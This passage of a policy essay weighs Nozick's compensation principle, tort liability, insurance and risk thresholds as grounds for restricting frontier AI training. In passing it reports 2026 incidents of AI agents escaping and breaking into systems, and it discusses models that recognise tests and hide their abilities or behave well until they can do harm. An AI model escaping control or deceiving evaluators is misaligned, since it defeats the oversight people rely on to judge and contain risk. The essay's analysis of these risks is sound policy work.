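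Nozick first tried to separate the driver from the manufacturer by limiting compensation to important activities that almost everybody does. But the result depends on how one describes the activity, because using a dangerous process is also a way of "earning a living", which almost everybody does. Training a frontier model can also be described either as developing software, which is a common business, or as something only a handful of companies in the world do.

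Nozick therefore based the rule on disadvantage, which he measured against the normal situation rather than against what the person would otherwise have had. A manufacturer who has to give up his most profitable process is worse off, but he is not disadvantaged if he has other profitable options. Nozick thought that perhaps the manufacturer's neighbours should pay him if the process were his only way to earn a living.

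Nozick never settled how far below normal someone must fall to count as disadvantaged, or who counts as normal. He admitted that he had no theory of disadvantage and was not "completely comfortable" using an unfinished principle. The philosopher Toby Handfield, in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, calls this a rather serious shortcoming and tries to infer what the idea must mean from how Nozick uses it. He imagines an independent who loves the thrill of hunting down people who have wronged him. Ordinary protective services would not make up for losing that thrill, yet Nozick would say that they leave him without a disadvantage. Handfield infers that disadvantage must be an objective measure that ignores a person's unusual tastes. On this reading, an engineer heartbroken at having to abandon the largest model in the world could not claim compensation for that distress.

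### When to pay the market price, the disadvantage or nothing

Handfield uses Nozick's idea of productive exchange to distinguish three situations in which one person might pay another to give something up. Roughly, an exchange is productive if it leaves the buyer better off than if the seller had nothing to do with her. Buying bread is productive in this sense, but paying a gangster not to burn down the bakery is not, because the baker would be just as well off if the gangster had never existed.

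If the exchange would be productive, anyone who takes the thing without asking owes its market price. Since only bargaining can reveal that price, Handfield sees a strong presumption against using force at all.

Sometimes a person who pays to stop a dangerous activity gains only relief from the danger, but the person creating the danger has a genuine purpose of his own, such as a driver with epilepsy who wants to get to work. Those who forbid the activity then owe him compensation only for the disadvantage the ban causes. Nozick reserved this treatment for activities risky enough to justify a ban. A neighbour who merely wants to build something hideous on his own land has a right to build it, and anyone who wants to stop him must buy his agreement.

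If a person threatens to do something only so that others will pay him not to, they owe him nothing. Nozick thought the same reasoning limits what people with honest motives can charge. A writer who has come across a damaging secret about someone may charge that person the royalties the book would lose by leaving it out, but not the most that person would pay to keep it quiet.

### A laboratory with $2 billion already spent

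Suppose a laboratory has already spent $2 billion on a frontier training run when the government forbids it to finish. All the figures here are invented. Finishing the run would cost another $500 million, and the model would then bring in $4 billion after the cost of serving customers. If the laboratory has to stop, it can use its machines and data to train a smaller, permitted model and make $1 billion after all further costs.

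From this point on, finishing the run is worth $3.5 billion to the laboratory and stopping is worth $1 billion. Full compensation would be the difference, $2.5 billion. The $2 billion already spent doesn't count, because it is gone either way.

If the run is dangerous and the laboratory sincerely wants the model, Nozick's rule requires compensation only for the laboratory's disadvantage. Its position seems closest to the manufacturer's, since it has lost its most profitable option but still has a profitable one. The government would therefore owe it nothing, even though the ban has made it $2.5 billion worse off.

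The laboratory could reply that Nozick never described a manufacturer who had already invested heavily in his process. Even with the smaller model, the laboratory will recover only $1 billion of the $2 billion it spent. It could argue that companies don't normally lose $1 billion to a rule that did not exist when they spent the money, and that it should get at least that much back. Nozick's remarks favour an award of zero, but without a theory of disadvantage they can't rule out $1 billion.

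Now suppose the run is harmless, and the government stops it because it wants the machines for its own research over the next few weeks. The government would owe the market price, because the public would gain something it would not have had if the laboratory had never existed. If the government were willing to pay up to $6 billion, any price between $2.5 billion and $6 billion would leave both sides better off. Splitting the gain evenly would mean paying $4.25 billion, but Nozick had no theory of a fair price that would favour the midpoint.

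If the laboratory had announced a run it never meant to finish, hoping that the government would pay it to stop, it would receive no compensation. The $2 billion it has spent is good evidence that it does intend to finish. A company that has only published a plan would find its intention harder to prove.

Permission to train the smaller model is a form of compensation in kind, which Nozick expressly allowed. Whether it removes the disadvantage depends largely on whether the laboratory's rivals all face the same limit. If they do, customers can't buy anything much better, and the estimate of $1 billion is reasonable. If rivals may finish similar runs because their security is better, the smaller model might sell for very little. The laboratory would then be more like the driver with epilepsy, since the government would have excluded it from something its competitors are allowed to do. The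 answer also depends on whether the laboratory belongs to a large company with other businesses or is a start-up that has put all its money into the run.

In most cases, permission to train a smaller model that people will buy is probably enough compensation. Paying more need not be a serious obstacle, since even the full $2.5 billion would cost about $7.35 per person in a country of 340 million.

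### From individuals to a dominant agency

Nozick still had to explain who may forbid risky acts. In his account, one protective agency comes to dominate a territory. Everyone, including its clients, has a right to resist punishment by a method that is unreliable, such as reading tea leaves, or that nobody has shown to be reliable. Its clients authorise the agency to resist for them, and it forbids independents to use such methods on them.

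But some of those clients are guilty, and it isn't clear what a guilty man can complain of when an unreliable method happens to reach the right verdict. Nozick therefore added that if someone knows an act would violate a person's rights unless some condition holds, he may not do it until he has put himself in the best feasible position to find out whether the condition holds. By this principle, an independent who relies on tea leaves acts wrongly even when his victim is guilty. A developer that knows its run would endanger strangers unless its sandbox is secure would have to check the sandbox as well as it feasibly could before starting. The principle applies equally to officials, because stopping a run that is in fact safe interferes with the developer's rights. Nozick addresses that problem by requiring compensation.

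Anyone may stop a person who uses a dangerous method of punishment, and the agency has no special right to do so. But when people disagree about which methods are dangerous, only the dominant agency is strong enough to act on its own judgment every time. Nozick called this a de facto monopoly because it rests on power rather than entitlement. The agency's clients must then compensate the independents, who can no longer credibly threaten to punish a client who wrongs them. The cheapest way is usually to protect the independents against those clients, at a reduced price if they can't afford the full one. Once the agency does this for everyone in the territory, it amounts to a minimal state.

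Nozick denied that the agency may punish someone just because it has not yet approved his method, since no individual has that right to pass on to it. He thought it may act only if the method is unreliable or there is too little public information to tell. An official who followed him could stop a training run if the developer had published no evidence that its containment works, but would find it harder to justify stopping a developer that had published good evidence and was only waiting for approval. In practice the difference might be small, because Nozick expected the agency to publish a list of approved methods and thought few people would dare to use one that wasn't on it.

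Nozick also thought that if the agency holds up an independent while it investigates a method of unknown reliability, and the method turns out to be reliable, it must pay *full* compensation for the delay. Suppose the government pauses the laboratory's run for three months, at a hypothetical cost of $300 million, and inspectors then find its containment sound. By the same reasoning, the government would owe $300 million, although it might have owed nothing for banning a dangerous run outright. That would give officials a reason to inspect quickly, but also an incentive to find fault.

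Nozick also limited bans on acts that merely make a later wrong more likely. He thought one country may attack another that has started the countdown on a weapon, even if the weapon has only a small chance of working. But it may not attack a country just because that country is growing stronger and might someday choose war, since the harm would then depend on a further decision. By the same reasoning, a government could forbid a training run in which the agents might escape by themselves, but it could not forbid training only because the company might later decide to release the model recklessly.

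### The anarchists reply

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rothbard's criticism of the state led Nozick to defend a minimal state. Rothbard and two other libertarian anarchists replied to Nozick in 1977.

Roy Childs, in *The Invisible Hand Strikes Back*, reversed Nozick's story. A new agency copies the dominant agency's methods exactly and charges less. The dominant agency can't call those methods unreliable without condemning its own, so it has no grounds for a ban. Its clients gradually leave, and the state shrinks into one company among many. This is a good argument against a permanent monopoly, but it doesn't refute the principle of compensation. It does limit the power to forbid, because a developer that copies containment methods the authorities already accept has a strong claim to proceed.

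Randy Barnett made a more basic objection in *Whither Anarchy?* He denied that people have a right to a reliable procedure, and held that what matters is the actual guilt of the person punished. Nozick's principle about knowledge is a fair answer to that. But Barnett also denied that payment can replace consent. If he is right, forbidding a peaceful activity and then paying for the disadvantage is a forced sale, which violates the seller's rights at any price. Anyone who accepts this must reject Nozick's rule altogether. They must also let the driver with epilepsy keep driving until he has an accident, unless they can show that driving in his condition already violates somebody's rights.

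Rothbard argued in *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State* that no real state had ever arisen in the way Nozick described. He also thought Nozick's idea of compensation assumed that someone could measure another person's losses. In his view, a single fervent anarchist would ruin the scheme, because no amount of police protection could compensate him for his horror that a state existed.

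The point about history matters for governments, because a process that never happened can't give them authority. It doesn't affect the principle, because anyone who forbids a risky act would owe compensation, however they came to have the power. The point about the fervent anarchist would defeat Nozick's rule if the rule required full compensation, but it doesn't, and Handfield's objective reading explains how Nozick could leave out the anarchist's horror. However, this reply means that some people will end up worse off, without their consent, for the sake of other people's safety, which is uncomfortably close to what side constraints were supposed to prevent.

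### When no single run is dangerous enough

The rule is harder to apply to risks that accumulate from many acts, each too safe on its own to justify a ban. Nozick thought that banning all of them would be stricter than necessary, since some could continue safely, but somebody would have to choose which ones. He held that an agency has only the rights that individuals give it, and that no individual has a right to decide which of several people whose acts are equally risky must stop.

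The people involved could agree to limit themselves, perhaps by drawing lots for permits they could sell. But each would do better by staying out while the others held back. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart had suggested that people who benefit from a cooperative scheme owe it their share of the restraint. Nozick rejected this. He imagined neighbours who each give up a day to run a public entertainment system, and thought that someone who had enjoyed a few of their songs would not owe them a day in return.

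Suppose five laboratories each plan a training run that would be tolerable by itself, but the public can safely accept only three. The principle of compensation determines what the government owes the two it stops, but not how to choose them. Nozick's theory therefore can't by itself justify a cap on total training, though this doesn't refute the principle. A government would need further authority, such as a democratic mandate, to set the cap and divide it among laboratories, and Nozick did not think a majority vote could create new rights.

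Nozick noticed one way around the problem. If the aim is only to bring the total danger below some level, those who want more safety can offer to pay people to stop, and the people who might stop will compete on price. The two laboratories with the least to lose would presumably withdraw for the lowest payments, without anyone having to use force. But a sixth company might then announce a run it never intended to start, just to collect a payment for cancelling it.

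## Whether making developers pay for damage could replace permission

People who object to bans and licences usually think, like Rothbard, that developers should pay for the harm they do. The prospect of paying gives a company a reason to be careful, and the government doesn't have to stop companies that might never have harmed anyone.

Tort law already handles most accidents this way. Its ordinary rule is negligence, under which an injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the injurer pays however careful it was. American courts reserve strict liability mainly for activities they consider abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and wants courts to treat frontier AI the same way. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes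 a model bill for legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that, for now, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to these developers.

### Shavell's four conditions

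In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue the injurer, and what each method costs to administer. His economic analysis can show whether liability would work as its supporters expect, but not whether a ban would wrong a developer.

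A developer knows far more about its models than any official does, because it chose the training data, sees the test results and can read its agents' logs. This favours liability, because a company that has to pay for accidents will use what it knows to prevent them, while an official may demand useless precautions and miss important ones. Weil stresses this point in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an AXRP podcast interview, where he says that liability doesn't require the government to know what makes a model safe. A company unsure about a model might decide for itself to wait six months for better tools. But even a developer may not know enough. OpenAI, for example, was slow to suspect its own agents of the July break-in at Hugging Face.

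In most industries, liability is cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only when somebody is hurt, while inspectors have to visit careful and careless companies alike. The saving is smaller for frontier AI, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and a trial about what a model might have done would need expensive experts on both sides. Liability also has drawbacks outside the courtroom. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier fears that liability rules that differ from state to state would stifle innovation and put small developers at a disadvantage. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to him.

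Liability deters a company only if its victims sue, and some victims, as in Anthropic's incidents, don't notice the harm. Ramakrishnan points out that if a criminal uses a model whose weights anyone can download, victims will struggle to show which model it was, whereas a company that runs a model for its customers can keep records. Even a victim who knows what happened may have no case. Ramakrishnan writes that tort law currently offers no remedy if a model repeatedly gets into someone's database without damaging it and the owner spends a lot of money on investigation and protection. He suggests that courts may need to create one. Much of what organisations lost in 2026 was this kind of expense.

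So far liability looks imperfect but repairable. Shavell's remaining condition, whether the injurer can pay, causes much more trouble.

### When the damage exceeds the company's worth

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion trains a model that might cause $100 trillion of damage. If it does, the company will lose everything it has and still cover only 1% of the damage. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, because no court judgment can make it pay more than it owns.

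If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand, the expected damage is $100 billion but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion. The company would therefore refuse to spend $2 billion on a precaution that removed the danger entirely, even though this would prevent expected damage worth fifty times the precaution's price. The company bears at most 1% of the expected damage, and that share falls to half a percent if there is an even chance that the victims fail to prove their case.

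On AXRP, Weil gives a more extreme example, in which a company has a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when assessing safety rules. By that measure, eight billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected loss of $80 billion. That exceeds the company's expected gain of $50 billion, so the gamble is bad for the world. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose only that much, so it would count the danger as an expected loss of $1 million and go ahead.

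Strict liability doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage. The other carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage but earns more. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to give up the more profitable release. Under negligence, he argues, it has some reason to choose the safer one, because a jury might decide that it had taken reasonable care and owed nothing.

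Another of his examples can be used to check how strong that incentive is. In it, a developer worth $5 billion might cause $200 billion of damage and can buy one of three sets of precautions. The last two columns are derived from his figures.

| Precautions | Cost | Remaining chance of disaster | Expected damage | Developer's expected total cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
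| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive precautions are clearly best for society, since they cost $150 million more than the advanced ones and prevent another $800 million of expected damage. Under strict liability, the developer would buy only the basic ones. Under negligence, it would buy the advanced ones if a court accepted them as reasonable care, because it would then pay $50 million and owe nothing after a disaster. But a court that weighed costs and benefits properly would require the comprehensive ones. Meeting that standard would cost the developer $200 million, while ignoring it would still cost only $60 million. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive precautions. On his own figures,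 the incentive is too small to make a developer that cares only about money adopt the comprehensive ones.

Weil has a different complaint about negligence, which he thinks covers only how carefully a company carries out an activity, not the decision to build a dangerous model that no known precaution would have made safe. This matters a great deal for training, where the choice is often whether to start at all. Ramakrishnan replies that courts do find such decisions careless, as when a company sells a drug too harmful for anyone to take. He seems right about what courts may do, but it is less certain that a jury would condemn a training run that every competitor was also carrying out.

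### Charging for the disaster that nearly happened

Weil would address the judgment-proof problem by making a company pay for having risked a catastrophe whenever a smaller accident reveals the risk. The court would add punitive damages, a sum beyond what the victim lost, to cover harms for which nobody could collect. These include extinction, a collapse of the legal system and any loss too large to insure. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tended to cover at most around $10 billion, which is enough for about a thousand deaths at the value regulators place on a life.

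In an example he gave in the same interview, a system has one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people, and one in a million of wiping out humanity. At $10 million a life, the first risk has an expected cost of $1 billion and the second $80 billion. A company that expected to pay $81 billion would take these dangers as seriously as if they were its own.

But the company pays only if a smaller accident occurs. If the chance of one is one in two, the punitive award has to be $162 billion for the company's expected liability to be $81 billion. If the chance is one in ten, the award has to be $810 billion, and if it is one in a hundred, $8.1 trillion, which would make the company judgment-proof again.

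Weil's scheme therefore assumes that warning accidents are much more common than catastrophes and resemble them enough for a court to see the connection. He would put the heaviest damages on accidents whose prevention would also have reduced the larger danger, so that a company couldn't lower its bill by preventing only the minor accidents. The break-ins of 2026 were warning accidents of roughly the right kind, since agents escaped and did limited damage. But a thief who used a model's stolen weights to build a weapon might give no warning, and a model that behaved well until it could do serious harm might not either.

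Another obstacle is that American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their size relative to the victim's loss. An award of $162 billion over a stolen database would almost certainly exceed that limit. Weil isn't very worried that juries will misjudge the risk. A company's incentives depend on the average award it expects, so he thinks random errors would cancel out, though a consistent bias would not.

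### How lawsuits can discourage safety testing

Ramakrishnan calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", because it can discourage companies from testing their models. If a test reveals a danger, victims can use the results to show that the model was capable of the harm and that the company knew, which may expose it to punitive damages. A company that never ran the test is harder to sue. Makers of toxic substances have the same incentive to avoid testing, but regulators can require them to test. He sees no comparable regime for frontier developers, although society depends on them for most of what it knows about the danger.

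Liability can also make a company more reckless after an accident, a problem economists call gambling for resurrection. If the company expects a ruinous judgment, it has little left to lose and may rush to build a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

Supporters of strict liability can answer that evidence of carelessness matters less under their rule, because the company pays whether or not it was careless. Ramakrishnan thinks this solves the problem only partly at best. Punitive damages would still depend on what the company knew, and a company that always has to pay for harm it causes has even more reason to avoid leaving proof that it was the cause. It might publish a model's weights, which leaves no record of who used the model for what, even though keeping the model on its own servers would be safer. Under a negligence rule, a jury could at least hold that choice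 against the company.

Weil's punitive damages may add to the problem, because they depend on how large a risk the company knew or should have known about. The "should have known" standard helps because it means ignorance is no excuse, but a jury will find it hard to say what a test would have shown if nobody ran it.

The events of 2026 are mixed evidence on whether fear of lawsuits keeps developers from disclosing incidents. Anthropic looked for break-ins by its own models and published what it found, so that fear doesn't always prevent disclosure. OpenAI confirmed the hijacking of the German wiki only after the press had reported it. It is not known what part lawyers played in either case.

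Ramakrishnan considers several ways a legislature could repair the incentives. It could impose extra damages on a company that failed to look for harm or hadn't hired independent investigators, or make directors personally liable after a catastrophe. He doubts that these measures would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks, with independent parties checking that they do. Weil answers that a government that knows little would find regulation even harder than liability, because a court has to estimate how large a risk was, while a regulator also has to know what to do about it.

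Ramakrishnan and Weil disagree less than it may seem, since both accept a mix of regulation and liability. Ramakrishnan wants to keep negligence suits as a backstop in case regulators are incompetent or too friendly with the industry. Weil argued for liability as the central pillar of AI governance in a talk announced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, but accepts regulation alongside it as long as the new rules don't take away the right to sue. The argument about perverse incentives is a good reason to make companies test their models and let outsiders check the results, but a government could do both without requiring permission for each training run.

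### Compulsory insurance

A government could also require developers to buy insurance. This would make more money available to victims and involve an insurer with a reason to be cautious, which is useful if a company's leaders don't believe their models are dangerous. Weil suggests that a regulator could set the required cover for a model based on the worst harm it might do. The company could then deploy the model if an insurer would sell it a policy it could afford. To deal with dangers that arise during training, the requirement would have to apply before training begins.

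Operators of American nuclear reactors must carry private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, all the operators contribute up to a fixed limit. Together, the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. A similar pool of AI developers would give each company a reason to worry about its rivals' safety as well as its own. But $16 billion would cover only about 0.016% of the damage from a $100 trillion catastrophe. American reactors also need a licence, so insurance has not replaced permission there.

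An insurance requirement is itself a prior restriction, because a company that can't find an insurer can't go ahead. The insurer has the power to refuse instead of an official, so someone who thinks that risk alone wrongs nobody has no more reason to accept this than a licence. The requirement could become a ban, since insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a price and might refuse everyone. For extinction, it would be too weak, because an insurer could cover that risk for almost nothing if nobody would be left to make a claim.

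### Paying everyone in advance

Because nobody could collect compensation after extinction, a proposal known as apocalypse insurance would make a developer pay everyone on Earth in advance for the risk it imposes on them. A developer that couldn't pay would have to stop. The payment is effectively a price for taking the risk, and it reverses Nozick's principle of compensation by giving money to the people in danger instead of those who are stopped. Its defenders think even a strict libertarian should accept it. They argue that someone who gambles with other people's lives and keeps the winnings is taking something from them, much as a thief does.

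By a rough calculation, AI companies would owe about $100 billion a year, or $13 for each person alive, if they had to pay for the risk of an AI apocalypse before 2100. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, have put that risk at 0.38%. If the world is worth twenty years of its economic output, or about $2,100 trillion, the expected loss is about $8 trillion. The annual figure assumes that companies pay this in 77 equal instalments.

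That sounds affordable for a large industry because the calculation values a life at only about $260,000. At the $10 million that American regulators use, the bill would be about $4 trillion a year. The $10 million figure is probably too high for the whole world, since poorer people would accept less money for the same risk, but a scheme that relied on this difference would be hard to defend. Oddly, under the same method, anyone whose work had a one-in-25-million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year.

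The most obvious objection is that nobody agrees on the probability. Insurers normally estimate it from past losses, and here there are none. Whoever chose the probability could use it to shut down almost any activity, including harmless ones, and libertarians want to keep that power from governments.

No single price would satisfy everyone, either. One person might accept a substantial risk of death for $1 million, and a rich person might refuse it at any price. If everyone has to agree, one refusal is enough to forbid the run. If the run can go ahead without everyone's agreement, the payment is the sort of forced sale Barnett objected to in Nozick's theory, except that the people at risk are now the unwilling sellers.

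A developer could also offer a share of future wealth instead of cash. For example, if it planned to keep 10% of the wealth created by a superintelligent AI and leave 90% to everyone else, it could offer to keep only 9%. If that wealth were vast, the extra share would be worth far more than $100 billion a year, but nobody would have received anything yet and the danger would be the same. However, a rule that accepted only cash might block a project with a 0.38% chance of disaster and a 99% chance of enormous benefits for everyone, because the developer couldn't raise the money. One compromise would be to let the company borrow against its future profits, since lenders would hand over real money only if they believed those profits would come.

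### Which harms liability can cover

Liability can be enough on its own when victims or their families survive to sue, can identify who caused the harm and can prove a loss that the law recognises, and when the developer or its insurer can pay. Many harms from released chatbots meet these conditions, including the suicides over which families have sued OpenAI. Break-ins like those of 2026 would meet them too if the law recognised the cost of investigating a break-in as a loss. For such harms, opponents of prior restriction have a strong case that a licence would add little.

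The further the possible damage exceeds what a company owns and can insure, the less the threat of having to pay for it adds to the company's incentive to take care. Liability can still encourage some care, but it can't replace a rule that applies beforehand. For extinction, it provides only whatever deterrence could come from Weil's punitive damages for earlier accidents. Shavell similarly concluded that the law should directly constrain major hazards to health and the environment. A direct constraint need not be a licence, since a government could instead require particular precautions or inspections.

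A libertarian could accept all this and still object that the failure of one remedy does not give anyone the right to use another. That is true, but the justification for grabbing the arm of the man with the revolver never depended on whether he could afford the damages. His inability to pay only defeats the suggestion that the flatmate should let him fire and claim compensation afterwards.

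## How much evidence of danger is enough

A government that restricts AI training before a catastrophe happens has to act on a prediction. Nobody knows the odds that a training run will end in disaster, and people who have studied AI for years disagree about whether the technology as a whole is almost certain to kill everyone or almost certain not to.

### What can stand in for proof of harm

Tests are the most direct evidence. A model that breaks into a replica of a hospital's network clearly has the skill to do so, but a failed attempt shows much less. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that testers can try only a small part of what users will later ask of a model, and that a model able to recognise a test may hide what it can do. Testers could then rely on the result only if they already trusted the model.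 Häggström's conclusion that such testing is, strictly speaking, useless is too harsh, because a test that uncovers a dangerous ability is still a good reason for caution. However, a clean result doesn't prove a model safe.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models an imperfect test in which a system's chance of failing equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10% risk would pass 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk 80% of the time, so a single pass hardly helps to distinguish them. Tests like this can't certify that a system is safe, though they can identify very dangerous ones. Before a training run begins, officials also have results only from earlier models, because the new system doesn't exist yet.

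Near misses, such as the break-ins of 2026, show that a safeguard people relied on has failed, but not how often such a failure would kill anyone. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact without having seen one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate how much rarer large ones are. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, observe that this works only because asteroids are a purely physical system. Nobody has found a similar way to use incidents such as password thefts to estimate the chance of mass deaths.

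A record without catastrophes is weak evidence of safety. If developers had completed 100 equally risky runs without a catastrophe, they could rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 3% per run. That limit would apply to the next model only if it were no more dangerous than the earlier ones.

An analyst can also work out, step by step, how a disaster would happen. For a biological attack, someone has to form a plan, obtain the pathogen, grow more of it, prepare it for use and release it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests asking different assessors how much a model would help with each step, which makes it harder for a company to steer the result. If the attacker has a 50% chance at each of the five steps, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time, but if the chance is 80% at each step, it succeeds about 33% of the time. A moderate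 disagreement about each step becomes a tenfold disagreement about the outcome, and the analyst may have missed another route. The exercise is still useful because it shows where a precaution would work.

Physicists on the Manhattan Project checked whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, and the first test went ahead in July 1945, though they wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". They had equations to work from, which nobody has for a new AI model.

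When tests and theory can't provide an answer, people rely on expert judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' median. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, few participants changed their minds after months of debate, even though they were offered money for persuading others.

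Recent estimates differ even more. In August 2025, Häggström put the current risk well into double-digit percentages. Bostrom says that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that year, regard superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as almost certain doom. These people weren't all answering the same question, since a forecast for this century differs from one that assumes somebody builds superintelligence. But that difference can't explain most of the gap between a fraction of 1% and near certainty.

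### Why the fall in risk matters, not the total

Cost-benefit analysis gives a simple rule. A government should restrict training when

(fall in the probability of catastrophe) × (size of the catastrophe) > cost of the restriction.

Suppose a one-year delay would lead to 6 million deaths that AI would have prevented, perhaps because new medicines would arrive a year later. A catastrophe that killed everyone would mean 8 billion deaths. Six million is 0.075% of 8 billion, so the delay would prevent as many expected deaths as it caused if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.075 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.925%.

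The rule depends on how much a ban would lower the risk, not on the total risk. Suppose a national ban would lead to 6 million deaths. An official might believe that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, but expect the ban to move the work abroad and lower that risk by just 0.01 percentage points. She should oppose the ban. If a colleague put the total risk at 0.38% but thought the ban would remove a quarter of it, the colleague should support the ban, because a fall of 0.095 points is enough to outweigh the deaths.

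Public debate is mostly about the total risk from AI. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that policymakers need to know how much an intervention would change that risk, and that for AI even the risk without an intervention is hard to define. Companies already work to make their models controllable, because customers won't buy a product that ignores instructions.

A pause could also leave the risk unchanged or increase it. A year's pause that nobody uses for safety work only postpones the danger. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, though he offers them as possibilities rather than findings. For example, work might shift to less scrupulous countries or to military programmes, or chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. He adds that even a failed campaign for a pause might attract money for safety research. Anyone who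 uses the rule has to estimate these effects too.

The rule also gives a life lost to delay the same weight as a life lost to a catastrophe. Someone who thinks it worse to kill a person than to fail to save one would accept a restriction even if it lowered the risk by less than 0.075 points.

### Häggström's 8,000 deaths and Aaronson's 2%

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and no sane passenger would agree to it. No one would worry about a chance of one in 10^30, since crossing a street is riskier. The difficult cases lie in between. If releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million risk of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, which is high for a single product.

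Häggström thinks the 8,000 expected deaths deserve serious weight, but he won't declare such a risk forbidden on that basis alone. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss is a disputed method. It recalls Pascal's wager, in which even a slim chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. The total becomes far larger if it includes future generations. With 10^16 possible future people, a one-in-a-million risk means 10 billion expected deaths. Häggström sympathizes with this argument but considers it an impractical detour, because he thinks AI threatens people who are already alive.

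The 8,000 expected deaths don't automatically favour restriction either. If a one-year delay eliminated a one-in-a-million risk but led to 6 million deaths, it would cause 750 times as many deaths as it prevented on average.

According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a more personal standard, the "Faust parameter", which is the highest probability of extinction that someone would accept in exchange for continued AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2%, arguing that AI might save humanity from the many other threats it faces. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, though it describes any such estimate as very speculative.

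Aaronson's 2% covers AI development as a whole, and Häggström warns against applying a figure like that to one model at a time. If each new model has a 2% chance of ending the world, the chance of surviving 34 of them is 0.98^34, or about 50%. Several companies that each release a few models a year could quickly release 34 between them. The calculation assumes that the risk stays at 2% however many earlier models prove harmless. It might fall as developers gain experience, or rise as models become more capable.

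### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is meant to let governments act before anyone has established how likely a harm is. In its weak version, a lack of scientific certainty doesn't justify doing nothing about a serious threat. The Rio Declaration of 1992 took roughly this position on environmental damage. Almost everyone can accept the weak version because it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough or what governments should do.

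The strong version of the precautionary principle forbids an activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters show that it is safe. A version for catastrophic risks applies only to enormous or irreversible losses, and gives extra weight to the worst outcome even when nobody can estimate its probability.

The economist James Broughel, in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* (2023), agrees with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that the precautionary principle is incoherent because it ignores the dangers of precaution itself. Broughel's example is golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by as much as ten years and caused many deaths. Similarly, a ban on AI training might delay a cure for a fatal disease. Under the strong version of the principle, a government would need proof that its choice was safe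 whether it allowed a training run or banned it.

This objection doesn't apply to the weak version, which allows weighing the dangers on both sides. It also has less force against the catastrophic version, since even a terrible delay in medicine wouldn't end humanity. But it applies again if the restriction could itself lead to catastrophe, for example by letting a reckless government take the lead. Defenders of the principle would then have to compare the two probabilities, which they had hoped to avoid.

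Even Broughel, a critic of regulation, accepts strict precautions when a harm is devastating, irreversible and fairly likely. He thinks it would be reasonable to restrict access to AI software that was likely to make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. Under his standard, people who want to restrict frontier training still have to show that the harm is fairly likely.

### Numerical limits on risk

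Regulators of other dangerous industries often choose a maximum risk in advance. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's annual risk of killing any given member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For risks between two such limits, operators in many industries must keep adding precautions until the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

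A one-in-a-million limit is strict for one person living near a power station but lax for a risk that everybody shares, as Häggström's example shows. Many regulators therefore set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, these limits range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the country and industry.

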